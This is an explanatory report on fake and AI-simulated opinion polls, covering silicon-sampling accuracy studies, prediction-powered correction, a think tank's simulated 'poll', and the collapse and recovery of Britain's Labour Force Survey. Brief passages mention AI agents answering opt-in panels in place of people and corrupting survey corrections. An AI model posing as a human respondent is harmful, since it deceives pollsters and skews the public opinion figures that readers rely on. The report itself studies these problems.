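In July 2026 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that works on statistical standards, warned that AI systems have no built-in way to detect when a publisher has changed or retracted a source. It cited a 2025 study by Mike Thelwall and colleagues, who asked ChatGPT to assess 217 retracted research articles, 30 times each. None of the 6,510 assessments mentioned a retraction. Deleting a poll from an aggregator's table helps only with services that read the current table. It doesn't remove copies on sites that nobody updates or figures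 that a model learned in training.

The same applies to official statistics, which offices routinely and honestly withdraw and revise. Someone who asks a chatbot for Britain's unemployment rate could get an estimate from before the series was suspended in 2023, with no mention of the suspension, or a first estimate that the office has since revised. The OECD argues that the quality of a statistic now depends on every step between the office and the reader, since a chatbot may drop the reference period or the revision footnote. It wants statistical offices to publish data in a form that machines can read reliably and to monitor how chatbots reword it. Better structure should help, though perhaps not by much. In one test the OECD cites, retrieval was 90.7% accurate on well-structured policy text and 85.6% accurate on a less structured collection.

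### What disclosure can catch

The professional bodies condemned the frauds, which their rules already forbade, but they cannot enforce those rules against forgers who aren't members. The American Association for Public Opinion Research, in a statement on Median (AAPOR (2026)), acknowledged that phony pollsters can be hard to identify and urged journalists to ask about methods. The Insights Association, which represents market researchers, called for vigilance and transparency, according to Research Live's *Insights Association calls for vigilance after fake US polls*.

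Disclosure rules require a pollster to say who paid for a poll and how the firm conducted it. They are good at catching pollsters who can't answer, such as Median, but they don't catch those who give false but competent answers. Radcliffe had anticipated this in August, two months before Wedgewood's confession, when she said that Median could conceivably have come up with plausible replies. She told the Associated Press that polling is "an industry built on trust."

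FiftyPlusOne now intends to meet new pollsters in person or by video call, and may also review their respondent-level data. It has banned any firm that Sims or Prater founds or runs, which works only if those are their real names. The *Times* did not directly answer when the *Washington Post* asked what it might change. Clement had already pointed out that pollsters who name no staff on their websites, including Wedgewood, accounted for 14% of the polls in the *Times* tracker for Congress nationally and for competitive Senate races. One of them, Quantus Insights, has since posted names and photographs. Another, SoCal Strategies, where Wedgewood's representatives claimed to have worked, took down its website and social media accounts after the *Post* contacted it, though that does not prove it faked anything.

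Raw data is a stronger test of a poll than a questionnaire, but forgers can now copy the pattern that a Pollfish file should have, because FiftyPlusOne has published it. They can also buy a small Pollfish survey to get a genuine file to imitate. An aggregator could ask Pollfish to confirm that the interviews took place, which a forger couldn't fake without an accomplice there.

Checking respondents' IDs and completion times would still miss fraud in a poll with real respondents. In August FiftyPlusOne banned The Public Sentiment Institute, which had surveyed Florida's primary for governor. Campaign finance records showed that candidate James Fishback's campaign had paid the firm $1,575 on 9 June, the day before it released a poll of the race that named no sponsor. The firm then admitted switching some respondents from another candidate, Jay Collins, to Fishback because it thought Collins's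 support in the twenties was implausibly high. Collins finished in the mid-20s and Fishback got 10%. FiftyPlusOne found the payment because of a tip, and learned about the altered answers only because the firm published an explanation of why its polls had been so wrong.

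## Polls answered by language models in place of people

In March 2026 The Public Sentiment Institute, which later altered answers in a Florida poll, released a poll of 373 people and 114 AI agents, according to Silver Bulletin's *AI polls are fake polls*. The agents were simulated respondents, language models that answer in place of people in silicon sampling. Unlike AI respondents in an opt-in panel, simulated respondents deceive anyone only if a pollster or journalist presents their answers as the views of real people.

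The simplest version takes four steps:

1. The researcher describes a person to a language model, for example a white man in Virginia aged 30 to 44, without a college degree, who earns between $50,000 and $100,000.
2. The researcher gives the model a survey question with its answer options and tells it to answer as that person.
3. A program repeats this for a few thousand descriptions whose mix of ages, races, incomes and places matches the population.
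4. The program averages the answers, weighting them if necessary.

Some researchers ask the model for the probability that the person would choose each option. Others skip the descriptions of individual people and ask what share of the country would choose each option.

Polling language models is attractive mainly because it costs less than polling people. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026) adds that models don't tire of long questionnaires, can stand in for people who are hard to reach, and could serve towns and candidates that can't afford a poll.

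### The first studies

In *Out of One, Many* (2023), Lisa Argyle and colleagues wrote short descriptions of real respondents to the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey of voters. GPT-3, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT, then predicted how each person had voted. Across three election years, the predicted and actual votes had a correlation of 0.90 to 0.94, according to Sleegers in *AI-generated survey data*. This was a tetrachoric correlation, which assumes that a continuous scale underlies each yes-or-no answer and so comes out higher than an ordinary correlation. The descriptions also included party and ideology, which predict most people's vote. Sleegers notes that the method works only for groups, and nobody should expect the individual predictions to match.

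In 2024 James Bisbee and four colleagues had ChatGPT predict the same survey's "feeling thermometers", on which people rate how warmly they feel towards various groups. The average ratings were fairly close to the real ones, but the simulated answers varied too little. According to Hou and Wang's *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* (2026), 48% of the regression coefficients, which describe how feelings differ with characteristics such as age or party, differed significantly from those in the human data.

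### How many people a model is worth

Models have improved a great deal since then. The most useful recent test is Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, which covers sixteen models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra. It expresses a model's accuracy as the number of randomly chosen people who would do equally well on average:

r = V / G

G is the model's squared error and V is the variance of one person's answer, both added up over the answer options and averaged over many questions. On a question that splits 60 to 40, V is 0.24 + 0.24 = 0.48. A model that predicts 70 to 30 is ten points off on both options, so its G is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02 and it is worth 0.48 / 0.02 = 24 people.

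On 961 questions from older surveys, the sixteen models were worth 6 to 23 respondents each. The training data of some models probably included the published results. Claude Fable 5.2 was worth 345 respondents on 21 questions from a widely cited US survey, but 13 to 79 on the other six survey programmes. Bang and colleagues therefore added 250 questions from polls taken in October and early November 2026, after every model's training had ended. On these questions the models were worth 7 to 49 respondents. The scores rose because most of the new polls came from the United States and Western Europe, where all the models do better.

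For each worth, the last column below gives the typical error of a poll of that many random respondents on a question that splits 60 to 40.

| Source of the estimate | Worth in respondents | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares for every option | 4 | 24 points |
| Average real answer to other questions with the same options | 8 | 17 points |
| Best model, older surveys | 23 | 10 points |
| Best model, polls taken after its training | 49 | 7 points |
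| The same question in the same poll a few weeks earlier | 286 | 3 points |
| Random sample of 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.5 points |

The best model's errors vary widely between questions. It beats its average score of 23 on three questions out of four, but the worst tenth of questions accounts for half of its squared error, and nobody knows in advance which questions those will be. On the surveys of Africa and Latin America, and on one global collection, the best model did only as well as a sample of 13 to 17 people.

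Combining several models helps little. If the sixteen models' errors were unrelated, their worths would add up to 207, but the best combination was worth only 25. When the strongest model missed by more than five points, the second strongest erred in the same direction 93% of the time. Averaging two equally good models whose errors have a correlation of ρ gives 2/(1 + ρ) times the worth of one, a gain of only 11% at ρ = 0.8. Agreement between models is therefore weak evidence that they are right.

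### What pollsters found when they tried it

Verasight, which sells surveys of real people and so has a commercial interest in the results, has run four experiments with language models as respondents. In the first, in 2025, the models' estimates of Trump's approval and the vote for Congress were off by 4 to 23 points, depending on the model, according to FlowingData's *Real polling asks real people unlike synthetic sampling* (2025). The average error in demographic groups was about 8 points, and some estimates for Black respondents were off by 15 points.

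In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns (2026) tried to build the strongest AI substitutes for poll respondents they could. They drew 1,000 real people's demographic profiles from census data and used about 15,000 Verasight interviews to estimate each person's party, ideology, 2024 vote, finances and news habits. GPT-5.4 then gave probabilities for every answer to 16 questions, and the team weighted the results as in an ordinary poll.

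The average error was 6.6 points. The error was 2.1 points for Trump's approval and 1.8 for the vote for Congress, about as much as two real polls of 1,000 people might differ by chance. It was 12.8 points for how much people had heard about the US strike on Venezuela in January, and 11.0 for a choice between tax cuts and social spending. Errors within party groups were larger than the overall average, at 10.4 points for independents, 11.7 for Republicans and 13.8 for Democrats. Raising the number of simulated people from 500 to 5,000 reduced the overall error from 6.8 points to 6.7.

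Pew also tested the method, for research only. Hou and Wang report that Chapekis and colleagues used it to reproduce three recent questionnaires from Pew's panel, and the results were off by about 12 points on average across nearly 300 questions. In Verasight's third experiment, on 52 questions mostly about subjects other than politics, the results were off by 14.5 points.

Other tests came out better. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) reports a preregistered test on 22 candidate questions. On a scale from 0 to 1, half of the errors were below 0.06 and 14 of the 22 were within 0.10, which is accurate enough to help someone choose between draft questions. Training on survey data also helps. In *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (2026), a model trained this way generated answers to whole questionnaires. On three measures of whether the answers were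 consistent with one another, it closed more than 80% of the gap between a model without that training and ordinary sampling variation. Joon Sung Park and colleagues gave models interviews and survey answers from 1,052 US adults, and the models then predicted 72.8% of those people's other answers correctly, compared with 60.4% from demographics alone. The same people repeated their own answers 79.5% of the time when asked again. However, models can only imitate people this well after someone has interviewed them at length.

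### The recorded failures

**Too little variation.** A model asked to answer as a person who fits a description tends to give the most likely answer nearly every time. If 60% of such people would say yes, a thousand runs of the model may give 950 yeses instead of 600. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) traces this to the way such models produce each answer. They can describe how opinions are spread better than they can give answers that match that spread. Asking the model for the probability of each answer avoids part of the problem.

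**Errors within groups.** Models can stereotype groups, as Kennedy complains, but they can also make groups look too similar. Verasight's first experiment asked for single answers, and the model exaggerated both sides of a question about housing. The fourth asked for probabilities, which may have encouraged the model to hedge, and Democrats and Republicans both came out too close to an even split. In either case the errors can cancel in the total. Hou and Wang give the example of two equal groups with true shares of 30% and 70%. If the model gives 50% for each, the overall figure is exactly right but the difference between the groups disappears.

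Accuracy also depends on who the model is imitating. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) cites a study of Singapore in which simulated answers were more accurate for young, male, Chinese and Christian personas, and much less accurate for Malays aged 35 to 44.

**New questions.** A model's training data includes thousands of polls on presidential approval but none on events that happened after training. In Verasight's first experiment, the simulated answers put the wrong side ahead on housing rules, a subject pollsters seldom ask about. Questions loosely tied to party are also hard to predict. In *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (Ku, 2026), models given some of a Taiwanese voter's answers correctly predicted 67% of the others on partisan attitudes but only 23% on sovereignty, a central issue in Taiwanese politics.

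A model's answers change when the order or labels of the answer options change. Hou and Wang cite a study of nine models whose answers did not reliably shift as people's do when the wording changes. A new model doesn't necessarily give better estimates. When Verasight moved to GPT-5 and added more facts about each person, its estimates of the vote for Congress became more accurate, but its estimates of Trump's approval became less accurate. A firm that changes models between two waves of a poll could therefore report a change in public opinion that was caused by the new model.

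### Real polls err too

Sellers of simulated research rightly point out that polls of real people have errors too. In Pew's 2021 comparison, opt-in samples missed their benchmarks by 5.8 points on average. The best Verasight simulation missed its own by 6.6 points. The questions and benchmarks differ, so these figures can't be used to rank the two methods, but the simulation's error on national averages is similar in size to that of a cheap opt-in sample.

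Some of the simulation's apparent error also comes from the polls it is compared with. Chance error in those polls contributes little. If the new polls in Bang and colleagues' test were each as precise as a random sample of 1,000 people, removing their chance error would raise the best model's worth from 49 random respondents to about 52. Lasting biases in those polls are harder to remove, and a model that learned from old polls may share them.

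The defence is weakest for errors that pollsters can detect or reduce. A pollster with too few respondents can interview more, but once a simulation reaches the limit of its accuracy, more runs don't improve it. Hou and Wang calculate that if the truth is 45% and the model's answer is 50%, a nominal 95% interval contains the truth 81% of the time with 100 simulated answers and 11% of the time with 1,000.

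On 2 November 2024, Aaru, a start-up that sells simulated research and was recently valued at $1 billion, gave Kamala Harris a 50.5% chance of winning the presidential election. Nate Silver's poll-based forecast gave her 48.2% on the same day, so on that evidence the simulation did about as well as the polls. Aaru's co-founder Cameron Fink called its results "within margin of error", but a margin of error measures the chance variation from sampling people at random, which Aaru had not done. Aaru and the accounting firm EY have also published two cases in which a simulation came closer than a survey to a real outcome, but they made neither prediction in advance.

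### A simulated poll in the news

On 19 March 2026 Heartland Forward, a think tank in Arkansas, launched a maternal health campaign with figures that Aaru had simulated. The think tank's announcement, *New National Research Finds Americans Ready to Act on Maternal Health* (2026), reported that 88% of Americans see maternal mortality as a serious problem, and used the words "poll" and "respondents" throughout. A paragraph at the end disclosed "a large-scale simulation-based polling methodology", but described it as surveying adults across the United States.

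The accompanying results sheet, Heartland Forward's *Maternal Health Poll* (2026), gave figures to a tenth of a percentage point and said that Aaru simulates thousands of individuals from demographic and behavioural data. It did not name a model or report any check against human answers, and it claimed that the approach, unlike traditional polling, is not subject to bias.

Axios covered the launch the same day and reported that a majority of people trust their own doctors and nurses, without mentioning that the people were simulated. It has since corrected this in part. Axios' *Olivia Walton* (2026) now calls Aaru "an AI simulation research firm" and carries an editor's note about the change, but still says the findings "show that a majority of people" hold this view. The correction came before 6 April, when two professors, Leif Weatherby and Benjamin Recht, criticised the story in a *New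 York Times* essay that mentions the editor's note and is quoted in Big Muddy Blog's *What is a public opinion poll without the public* (2026). On 31 March, Axios' local story *Heartland Forward targets maternal mortality — but Arkansas lags* repeated the 88% as the think tank's data, and it has no note about simulation.

The reported majorities were small, at 52.6% for physicians and 52.1% for nurses. An error a third the size of Verasight's average could erase them. The results sheet also compared racial groups, rural areas and individual states, and simulations are less accurate for small groups than for the whole country. The figures may still be roughly right, but Heartland Forward published nothing that would let readers check.

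In July the same campaign commissioned a poll of 1,001 registered voters. Axios' *Poll* (2026) gives its dates, sample size and margin of error, and reports that 77% said maternal health in America needs to improve. It doesn't mention the March simulation. The wording and population differ between the two, so the July poll neither confirms nor refutes the 88%.

### Correcting a model with real answers

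A pollster can use a model's predictions safely by measuring their error on real people and subtracting it. The method, prediction-powered inference, needs three things: real answers from n people drawn at random, profiles of a much larger group of M people from the same population, and a model that predicts an answer from a profile. Write Y for a person's real answer (1 for yes, 0 for no) and f for the model's prediction. Then

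estimate = (average of f over the M profiles) − (average of f − Y over the n respondents)

In a hypothetical poll, the model predicts 58% yes on average across 100,000 profiles. For the 500 people whom the pollster interviews, it predicts 57%, but only 51% of them say yes. The model's prediction for this group is six points too high, so the pollster subtracts six points from 58% and estimates 52%. If the model is wrong by the same amount for everyone, the subtraction removes the error completely. The method works whatever the model's quality, as long as the 500 are a true random sample.

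Quality determines how much precision the pollster gains. The variance of the estimate is

variance = Var(f)/M + Var(f − Y)/n

With 100,000 profiles, the first term is negligible. If people split evenly on a question, their answers have a variance of 0.25, so an estimate from 500 real answers alone has a variance of 0.25/500 = 0.0005. If the prediction error has a variance of 0.20, the corrected estimate has a variance of 0.20/500 = 0.0004, the same as an estimate from 0.25/0.0004 = 625 real answers alone.

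| Variance of the prediction error | 500 real answers are worth | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 833 | 3.4 points |
| 0.20 | 625 | 3.9 points |
| 0.25 | 500 | 4.4 points |
| 0.30 | 417 | 4.8 points |

If the variance stays at 0.25, the pollster gains nothing, and if it is higher, the predictions make the poll less precise. Statisticians prevent this by multiplying f by a number λ in both terms and choosing the λ that minimizes the variance. At worst, λ is zero and the result is the ordinary poll. When M is very large, the best λ gives n answers the precision of n/(1 − ρ²) answers in an ordinary poll, where ρ is now the correlation between the predictions and the real answers across individuals. Matching the precision of 625 answers requires a ρ of at least 0.45.

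That condition is hard to meet, because it depends on how well the model tells people apart. A model that gives every profile the correct national average contributes nothing. In the best case Hou and Wang cite, on diet, the correction added about 14% to the effective sample size, which corresponds to a ρ of roughly 0.35. Without the adjustment by λ, the correction reduced precision.

Bang and colleagues use a simpler method that combines people's answers with a model's, counting the model as a number of extra respondents. Their estimates from 100 people plus the model were about as accurate as estimates from 123 people alone. In a poll of 1,000, the best models would be equivalent to only 2% to 5% more respondents, a gain that hardly justifies having to explain the method.

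Counting simulated people as if they were real can make a poll much less accurate. By the same formula, 500 real respondents and 5,000 simulated ones from a model worth 23 people are together worth about 28 people if every answer counts equally. Even if the Public Sentiment Institute's 373 people were a random sample, they and its 114 agents would together be worth about 253 people with such a model and 372 with a model worth 49, so the agents would at best have added nothing.

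The mixture is more promising for small groups. Given only a description of a group, such as young voters, the best model gave as much information as polling 27 of its members. When Bang and colleagues added the real result for the whole population to the prompt, that rose to 163. Most of the gain comes from arithmetic. The model makes similar errors for the group and for everyone, so adding its predicted gap to the real overall figure cancels much of the error. This is a real improvement for a poll of 1,000 people that includes 100 young voters. However, the groups came from one US pollster during an election season, and the predicted gap would be wrong for a group whose opinion has just moved away from everyone else's.

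### What the professions and the sellers say

Pew has ruled the method out for its published work. In the May 2026 interview with Pew Research Center, Kennedy says AI may eventually imitate people's answers more accurately, but she would still object because polls exist to let the public tell its leaders what it is going through. The poll aggregator FiftyPlusOne announced on its blog in March that it would exclude any poll with AI-generated respondents, including polls that combine them with real people (50+1, 2026). It also gave a statistical reason, which is that averaging polls works because different firms make partly different errors, and simulations share the same ones.

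In June, members of AAPOR, the American pollsters' association, voted for new rules on how to describe simulated data, but AAPOR has not banned simulation. Under its *Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026), only human beings count as respondents, and researchers should not use "poll" or "survey" for data that AI created. Anyone who includes simulated cases must label them, explain how they were generated, and give the number of human responses. If people and simulations are mixed, the description must make that clear. Researchers must also disclose how humans checked the AI's output, or say that they don't know.

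Heartland Forward's release came out three months earlier, and under the new wording it could not call its figures a poll. But AAPOR cannot enforce this wording, or its rules against forged polls, on non-members. The wording also does not require accurate figures, so a release could follow all of it and still be 12 points off.

The firms disagree about whether simulations can replace polls. Fink predicted in 2024 that no traditional poll would exist by the next general election, and Aaru still says it is more accurate than polling. Ben Warner, co-founder of its British rival Electric Twin, told Silver Bulletin that simulations and polls are different tools and that simulations are "not a crystal ball". He also argues that academics' failures don't show that a well-funded company will fail. Electric Twin averages predictions from several models and prompts, and in a comparison that Warner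 shared with Silver Bulletin, it beat a published academic method. Bang and colleagues' finding on shared errors suggests that the averaging adds little, though they didn't test models trained on clients' own data, which Electric Twin also uses. The firms could test their accuracy by publishing predictions for questions that nobody has asked yet, then paying for a random-sample survey that asks them.

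### Where the fresh answers come from

All of these methods need new interviews to keep working. The best Verasight simulation relied on 15,000 real interviews, which would cost about $65,000 to $70,000 to collect on the company's panel. Morris and colleagues point out that training a model to predict opinion about a new event would require surveying people about that event first, which defeats the purpose.

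Results from other pollsters help a model much less than results from the same survey. On four weekly reports of a US poll, Claude Fable 5.2 was worth 30 respondents when it saw no real answers, 31 when it saw recent results from other pollsters, and 54 when it saw half of the same survey's results. If many firms switched to simulation, later models would have fewer real polls to learn from, and some of the published figures they learned from would be simulated. 50+1 warns that polls and simulations could end up based on each other instead of on actual opinion.

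Prediction-powered inference fails in the same way if AI has answered some of the interviews. Suppose a tenth of the 500 "real" respondents in the example are AIs that answer exactly as the pollster's model predicts. The model's measured error for them is zero, so the correction shrinks from 6 points to 5.4 and the estimate is 0.6 points too high. The errors would also usually vary less, so the poll would report a smaller margin of error.

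## Britain's Labour Force Survey

The official surveys that private pollsters rely on for weighting also have response problems. Britain's unemployment rate comes from the Labour Force Survey, which the Office for National Statistics (ONS) runs with Northern Ireland's statistical agency. In October 2023 ONS stopped publishing the survey's estimates because it no longer trusted them. It resumed publishing them in February 2024 without the regulator's quality mark, and now plans to replace the survey without trying to regain the mark.

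### Five interviews in a year

ONS draws addresses at random and aims to interview each household five times, 13 weeks apart. Every quarter a new group of households replaces the oldest, so about 80% of the sample stays the same from one quarter to the next (ONS, 2026).

The overlap makes changes easier to measure, because some of the chance error is the same in both quarters and cancels out. If each quarter's estimate has a standard error s (the typical size of its chance error), the standard error of the change is

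s × √(2 × (1 − k × r))

where k is the share of the sample that overlaps and r is the correlation between a person's status in one quarter and in the next. With no overlap the result is 1.41s. With k at 0.8 and r at a hypothetical 0.7, it is 0.94s, a third lower. Households interviewed in January have their next interview in April, so January and February have no households in common, and differences between them are mostly noise.

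If one adult in a household is out, another may answer for them, and in early 2026 36.6% of answers in Great Britain were given this way. If a household misses an interview, ONS can carry its previous answers forward for one quarter, so someone who has lost a job in the meantime still counts as employed.

### How response fell

ONS says the response rate has been falling for several decades. Thomas (2026), writing for the payroll company Deel, puts it at 47.6% in summer 2013 and 14.6% ten years later. The rate fell more steeply in 2020, when interviewers telephoned people instead of visiting their homes. ONS (2024) acknowledges that this increased nonresponse bias, and that weighting by whether people own or rent their homes corrected only part of it.

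ONS compensated by sampling more addresses. The table below compares the response rate with the number of new addresses per quarter. Most of the rates come from *State of the Statistical System 2026*, the annual report of the Office for Statistics Regulation (OSR), which checks official figures in the UK.

| Quarter | Response rate, Great Britain | New addresses, relative to before the pandemic |
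|---|---|---|
| Jan–Mar 2020 | 36.2% | 100% |
| Jan–Mar 2021 | 23.6% | 200% |
| Jan–Mar 2022 | 22.6% | 150% |
| Jan–Mar 2023 | 16.9% | 155% |
| Jul–Sep 2023 | 12.7% | 100% |
| Jan–Mar 2024 | 16.7% | 155% |
| Jan–Mar 2025 | 21.3% | 155% |
| Jan–Mar 2026 | 25.1% | 155% |

The total response rate for 2026 was 25.1%, according to ONS's quality report. The regulator's list gives 33.4%, which would mean that response had nearly recovered, but that figure covers first interviews only.

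In July 2023 ONS cut the number of new addresses back to its pre-pandemic level, which was bad timing because response was still falling. The cut reached only one of the five groups of households that quarter, so it reduced the total number of addresses by about 7%. The response rate had fallen by a quarter since the start of the year, and this fall accounted for most of the drop in responses.

Another decision may have reduced the number of interviews. During the pandemic, ONS began to count households as refusals if they had given no interview in two consecutive quarters, and interviewers did not try them again in the next quarter. This reduced the work of overstretched staff, and such households were less likely to answer anyway. ONS paused the practice in October 2023, revived it in July 2024 and dropped it in December 2025.

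### Three figures in place of a survey

The problem became acute in the interviews for August 2023. The ONS postponed the October release by a week, and on 24 October published only three headline estimates, for employment, unemployment and economic inactivity (people who neither have a job nor are looking for one). The Institute for Employment Studies could not produce its usual briefing because there were no figures for different groups of people (*October Labour Market Statistics*, 2023).

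ONS had started from the survey's estimates for May to July and moved them forward using the growth rates of two administrative series. One was the Pay As You Earn records, in which employers report wages to the tax authority. The other was the Claimant Count, the number of people receiving benefits mainly because they are unemployed. For unemployment the method amounts to

new estimate = last survey estimate × (claimants now ÷ claimants then)

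The result for June to August was an unemployment rate of 4.2%, up 0.2 points, as Personnel Today (2023) reported.

This was a sensible stopgap, but it worked only while the numbers of claimants and unemployed people rose and fell together. Many unemployed people can't claim, and some claimants have jobs. In summer 2024 a change in the benefit rules added about 120,000 people to the Claimant Count. If ONS had still been using the substitute, it would have reported the rule change as a rise in unemployment.

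ONS hoped to bring the survey back in December 2023 but did not do so until February 2024. The regulator had already removed the estimates' accreditation in November 2023. Accreditation marks statistics that meet the regulator's code of practice.

### What a small sample does to the figures

The survey's dataset for October to December 2025 contains 77,927 people. According to ONS, that is 33,689 more than at the low point in July to September 2023, so the dataset then contained 44,238. The standard error of an estimated share p from n people is about √(p(1 − p)/n), so it is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size. Since √(77,927/44,238) is 1.33, chance errors were about a third larger at the low point than in late 2025.

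The last column below assumes an unemployment rate of 5% and a simple random sample in which just over half of the people are in the labour force, as in late 2025. The true margins differ somewhat, because people in the same household resemble each other and weighting affects precision.

| Quarter | People in the dataset | Standard error (late 2019 = 1) | Margin of error on 5% unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|
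| Oct–Dec 2019 | 84,062 | 1.00 | ±0.20 points |
| Jul–Sep 2023 | 44,238 | 1.38 | ±0.28 points |
| Oct–Dec 2025 | 77,927 | 1.04 | ±0.21 points |
| Jan–Mar 2026 | 80,078 | 1.02 | ±0.21 points |

The counts include answers carried forward from the previous quarter, which made up about 16% of the dataset in late 2025. Dojan (2024), in *ONS reports progress on labour force data collection*, gives only 29,220 individual responses for the low point. If that figure excludes carried-forward answers, as it probably does, they made up a third of the low-point dataset, which ONS decided not to use. Counting only new answers, chance errors at the low point were about 50% larger than in late 2025.

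The smaller sample harms estimates for small groups more than the national unemployment rate, where an extra tenth of a point of uncertainty would not by itself justify suspending publication. In late 2025 the sample for Great Britain contained only 1,628 unemployed people. An estimate based on k of them has a relative standard error of roughly 1/√k. For a region or age group with 100 unemployed people in the sample, an estimated rate of 5% has a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 6%. With the 2023 sample, the same group would have included about 57 unemployed people, and the interval would have been 3.7% to 6.3%. Sampling error alone can move such a rate by a point between quarters.

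The survey also depends on population figures from outside sources. ONS uses interviews to estimate the share of people who have jobs, then scales this up to a national total using population figures by age, sex and area. In 2021 these figures still came from projections based on 2018, according to ONS (2021), so they assumed migration and death rates from before the pandemic. In December 2024 ONS described the effect of reweighting the estimates back to 2019 with newer population figures, and it expects first results from another reweighting this year. The survey's current estimate is about 29.9 million employees, so a population total 1% too low would reduce it by about 300,000. An error in the mix of ages would also distort the employment rate.

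### The workers missing from the survey

The last problem, which would have affected even a large sample, was that people with jobs had become less likely to answer. The Resolution Foundation, a think tank that studies living standards, pointed out in *Get Britain's Stats Working* (2024) that the survey showed a much smaller rise in jobs since 2019 than payroll and employer data. It estimated that the survey had missed 930,000 workers, The Independent reported. Among other signs, Corlett (2025) notes that the number of people receiving disability benefits rose by 38% in the survey between 2019 and 2022, but by 22% in the benefit records.

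The survey's usual weights, such as age and area, cannot reveal this kind of bias. ONS can now look for it because it has linked survey respondents to their payroll records. *Building a clearer picture of the labour market* (McKeown and Ayoubkhani, 2026) describes early results from adjusting the weights so that the number of employees in the sample matches the payroll total, after allowing for differences in how the two sources define an employee.

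The survey overcounted employees at the height of the pandemic and undercounted them between 2022 and 2024. The adjustment raised the employment rate at the beginning of 2024 by 0.8 percentage points. That is about a third of a million workers, given roughly 42 million people of working age in Great Britain, and a much larger error than expected from the sample size alone. The adjustment made little difference throughout 2025.

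The correction is smaller than the Resolution Foundation's. McKeown and Ayoubkhani attribute this to the linking, which separates real errors from differences of definition. They present the work as a proof of concept and have not revised the official series.

Unemployment changes much less. Suppose that out of every 100 people of working age, 75 are employed, 4 are unemployed and 21 are inactive. The unemployment rate is 4/79, or 5.1%. If the correct number of employed people is 75.8, and the other two groups shrink in proportion, there are 3.9 unemployed people and the rate is 4.9%. Most of the missing workers come out of the inactive group because it is much larger. The payroll records don't show who is looking for work, so if jobseekers are less willing to answer than other people without jobs, this adjustment would not account for that.

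### Recovery

ONS raised the payments to respondents, hired more interviewers, resumed visits to homes in late 2023 and increased the number of new addresses again in January 2024. Because the survey interviews each household five times, such changes take at least 15 months to affect the whole sample. By January to March 2026 the dataset had 80,078 people, only 3,984 fewer than in late 2019.

Much of that recovery comes from asking more households. ONS completed 8,586 first interviews in early 2026, compared with 8,963 in late 2019, but it sampled about 55% more addresses to get them. Each address now yields about three fifths as many first interviews as before the pandemic. A larger sample does not reduce nonresponse bias, and in a 2025 quality review ONS still found the sample less representative than before the pandemic.

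Improvements to the survey have also made changes in employment harder to interpret. If the survey now reaches working people whom it used to miss, employment appears to rise even when nobody has been hired. In October 2026 the survey showed 314,000 more employees than a year earlier, while payroll records showed 92,000 fewer, according to EconoTimes' *UK Survey Improvements Likely Raised Employment Growth Estimates Temporarily* (2026). ONS thinks the improvements probably inflated the survey's estimate of employment growth, and it advises using payroll records to track changes in employment. Payroll records leave out the self-employed, who make up about one in seven workers in the survey.

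The November figures also conflicted. Unemployment fell to 4.6%, but the number of claimants rose and payrolls shrank by 32,000. Some of the conflict arises because the three sources measure different things, but nobody can yet say how much. Curtis (2026), a Member of Parliament, complains in *We don't know how many people are unemployed* that ministers are blamed or credited for changes that may not have happened.

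### The online replacement

ONS has been building a successor, the Transformed Labour Force Survey, which asks people to answer online first. Interviewers then telephone or visit some of those who don't. OSR's *Update report Labour Force Survey Transformation* (2026) describes the survey's two parts. The Core survey takes about 15 minutes, follows the same households over time and covers essentials such as employment status and hours. The larger Plus survey goes to about 90,000 households a quarter and collects local and social detail.

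In October 2023, when ONS delayed figures from the Labour Force Survey, it said the first figures from the Transformed Labour Force Survey would appear in spring 2024. It later planned to switch to the new survey in November 2026, but an assessment with the main users of the data in July 2026 confirmed that the survey was not ready. Under the current plan, there will be another full assessment in July 2027, and ONS will switch in November 2027 if the evidence supports it (McKeown and Lambert, 2026, *The road ahead for the Transformed Labour Force Survey*).

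One difficulty is recording industry and occupation accurately when people describe their own jobs on a web page, with no interviewer to ask what they mean. People may also answer the same question differently online and by telephone. ONS has run the two surveys side by side to measure this, but had not published the comparison when the regulator reported in April. In *Progress against 2025 recommendations* (2026), OSR judged that ONS had fully met four of OSR's twelve recommendations and partly met the other eight. ONS has listed its criteria for switching but not the level of quality it would require, so it could accept lower quality if the date starts to slip again.

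Running both surveys at once is a strain. In May 2026 a systems error assigned too many telephone interviewers to the new survey, and the old one lost about 1,200 household interviews, or 19% of its repeat interviews. To test the effect, ONS deleted similar interviews from earlier quarters, filled the gaps with old answers and recalculated the estimates, repeating this 10,000 times for each quarter. The headline rates rarely moved by more than 0.1 percentage points. Estimates of hours worked were affected slightly more.

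### The reviews and the regulator

Two official reviews in 2025 looked at ONS as a whole. Sir Robert Devereux's review, published in June, concluded that ONS needed to make a sustained effort to improve its core statistics and to change how it was led. The regulator's review of economic statistics, finished in November, led ONS to publish improvement plans and report on them every quarter. By April 2026 ONS had met 65 of the 93 milestones due in the previous year, according to *Letter from James Benford* (2026), Beyond the Vote's summary of an ONS letter to Parliament. The post of National Statistician, the country's top statistical job, had been vacant for six months when the regulator published its annual report in June 2026.

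According to that report, 4 statistics lost their accreditation through suspension or cancellation in 2023/24, 16 in 2024/25 and 23 in 2025/26. Fourteen of the 16 were linked to the Labour Force Survey or to the Annual Population Survey, which combines some Labour Force Survey interviews with extra ones to give local detail. They included Scottish and Welsh government figures and statistics on health and well-being.

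Of the latest 23, only four had that cause. Another 13 came from other problems with quality or methods, and five from changes in which body produced the figures. OSR argues that the increase is partly a good sign, because it shows that the system warns users when figures fall short. That is a fair point, since a statistic that keeps its accreditation when it shouldn't is worse than one that loses it. But response rates in the same report show that the underlying problem is widespread. The Wealth and Assets Survey's response rate fell from 65% in 2014–16 to 29% in 2022–24, and the National Survey for Wales's fell from 54% in 2018/19 to 19% in 2024/25.

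### Whether AI has anything to do with it

The response rate had fallen to less than half its 2013 level by early 2022, before ChatGPT existed, so AI did not start the decline. Of the households that did not take part in early 2026, 62.8% refused outright and interviewers could not reach another 15.3%.

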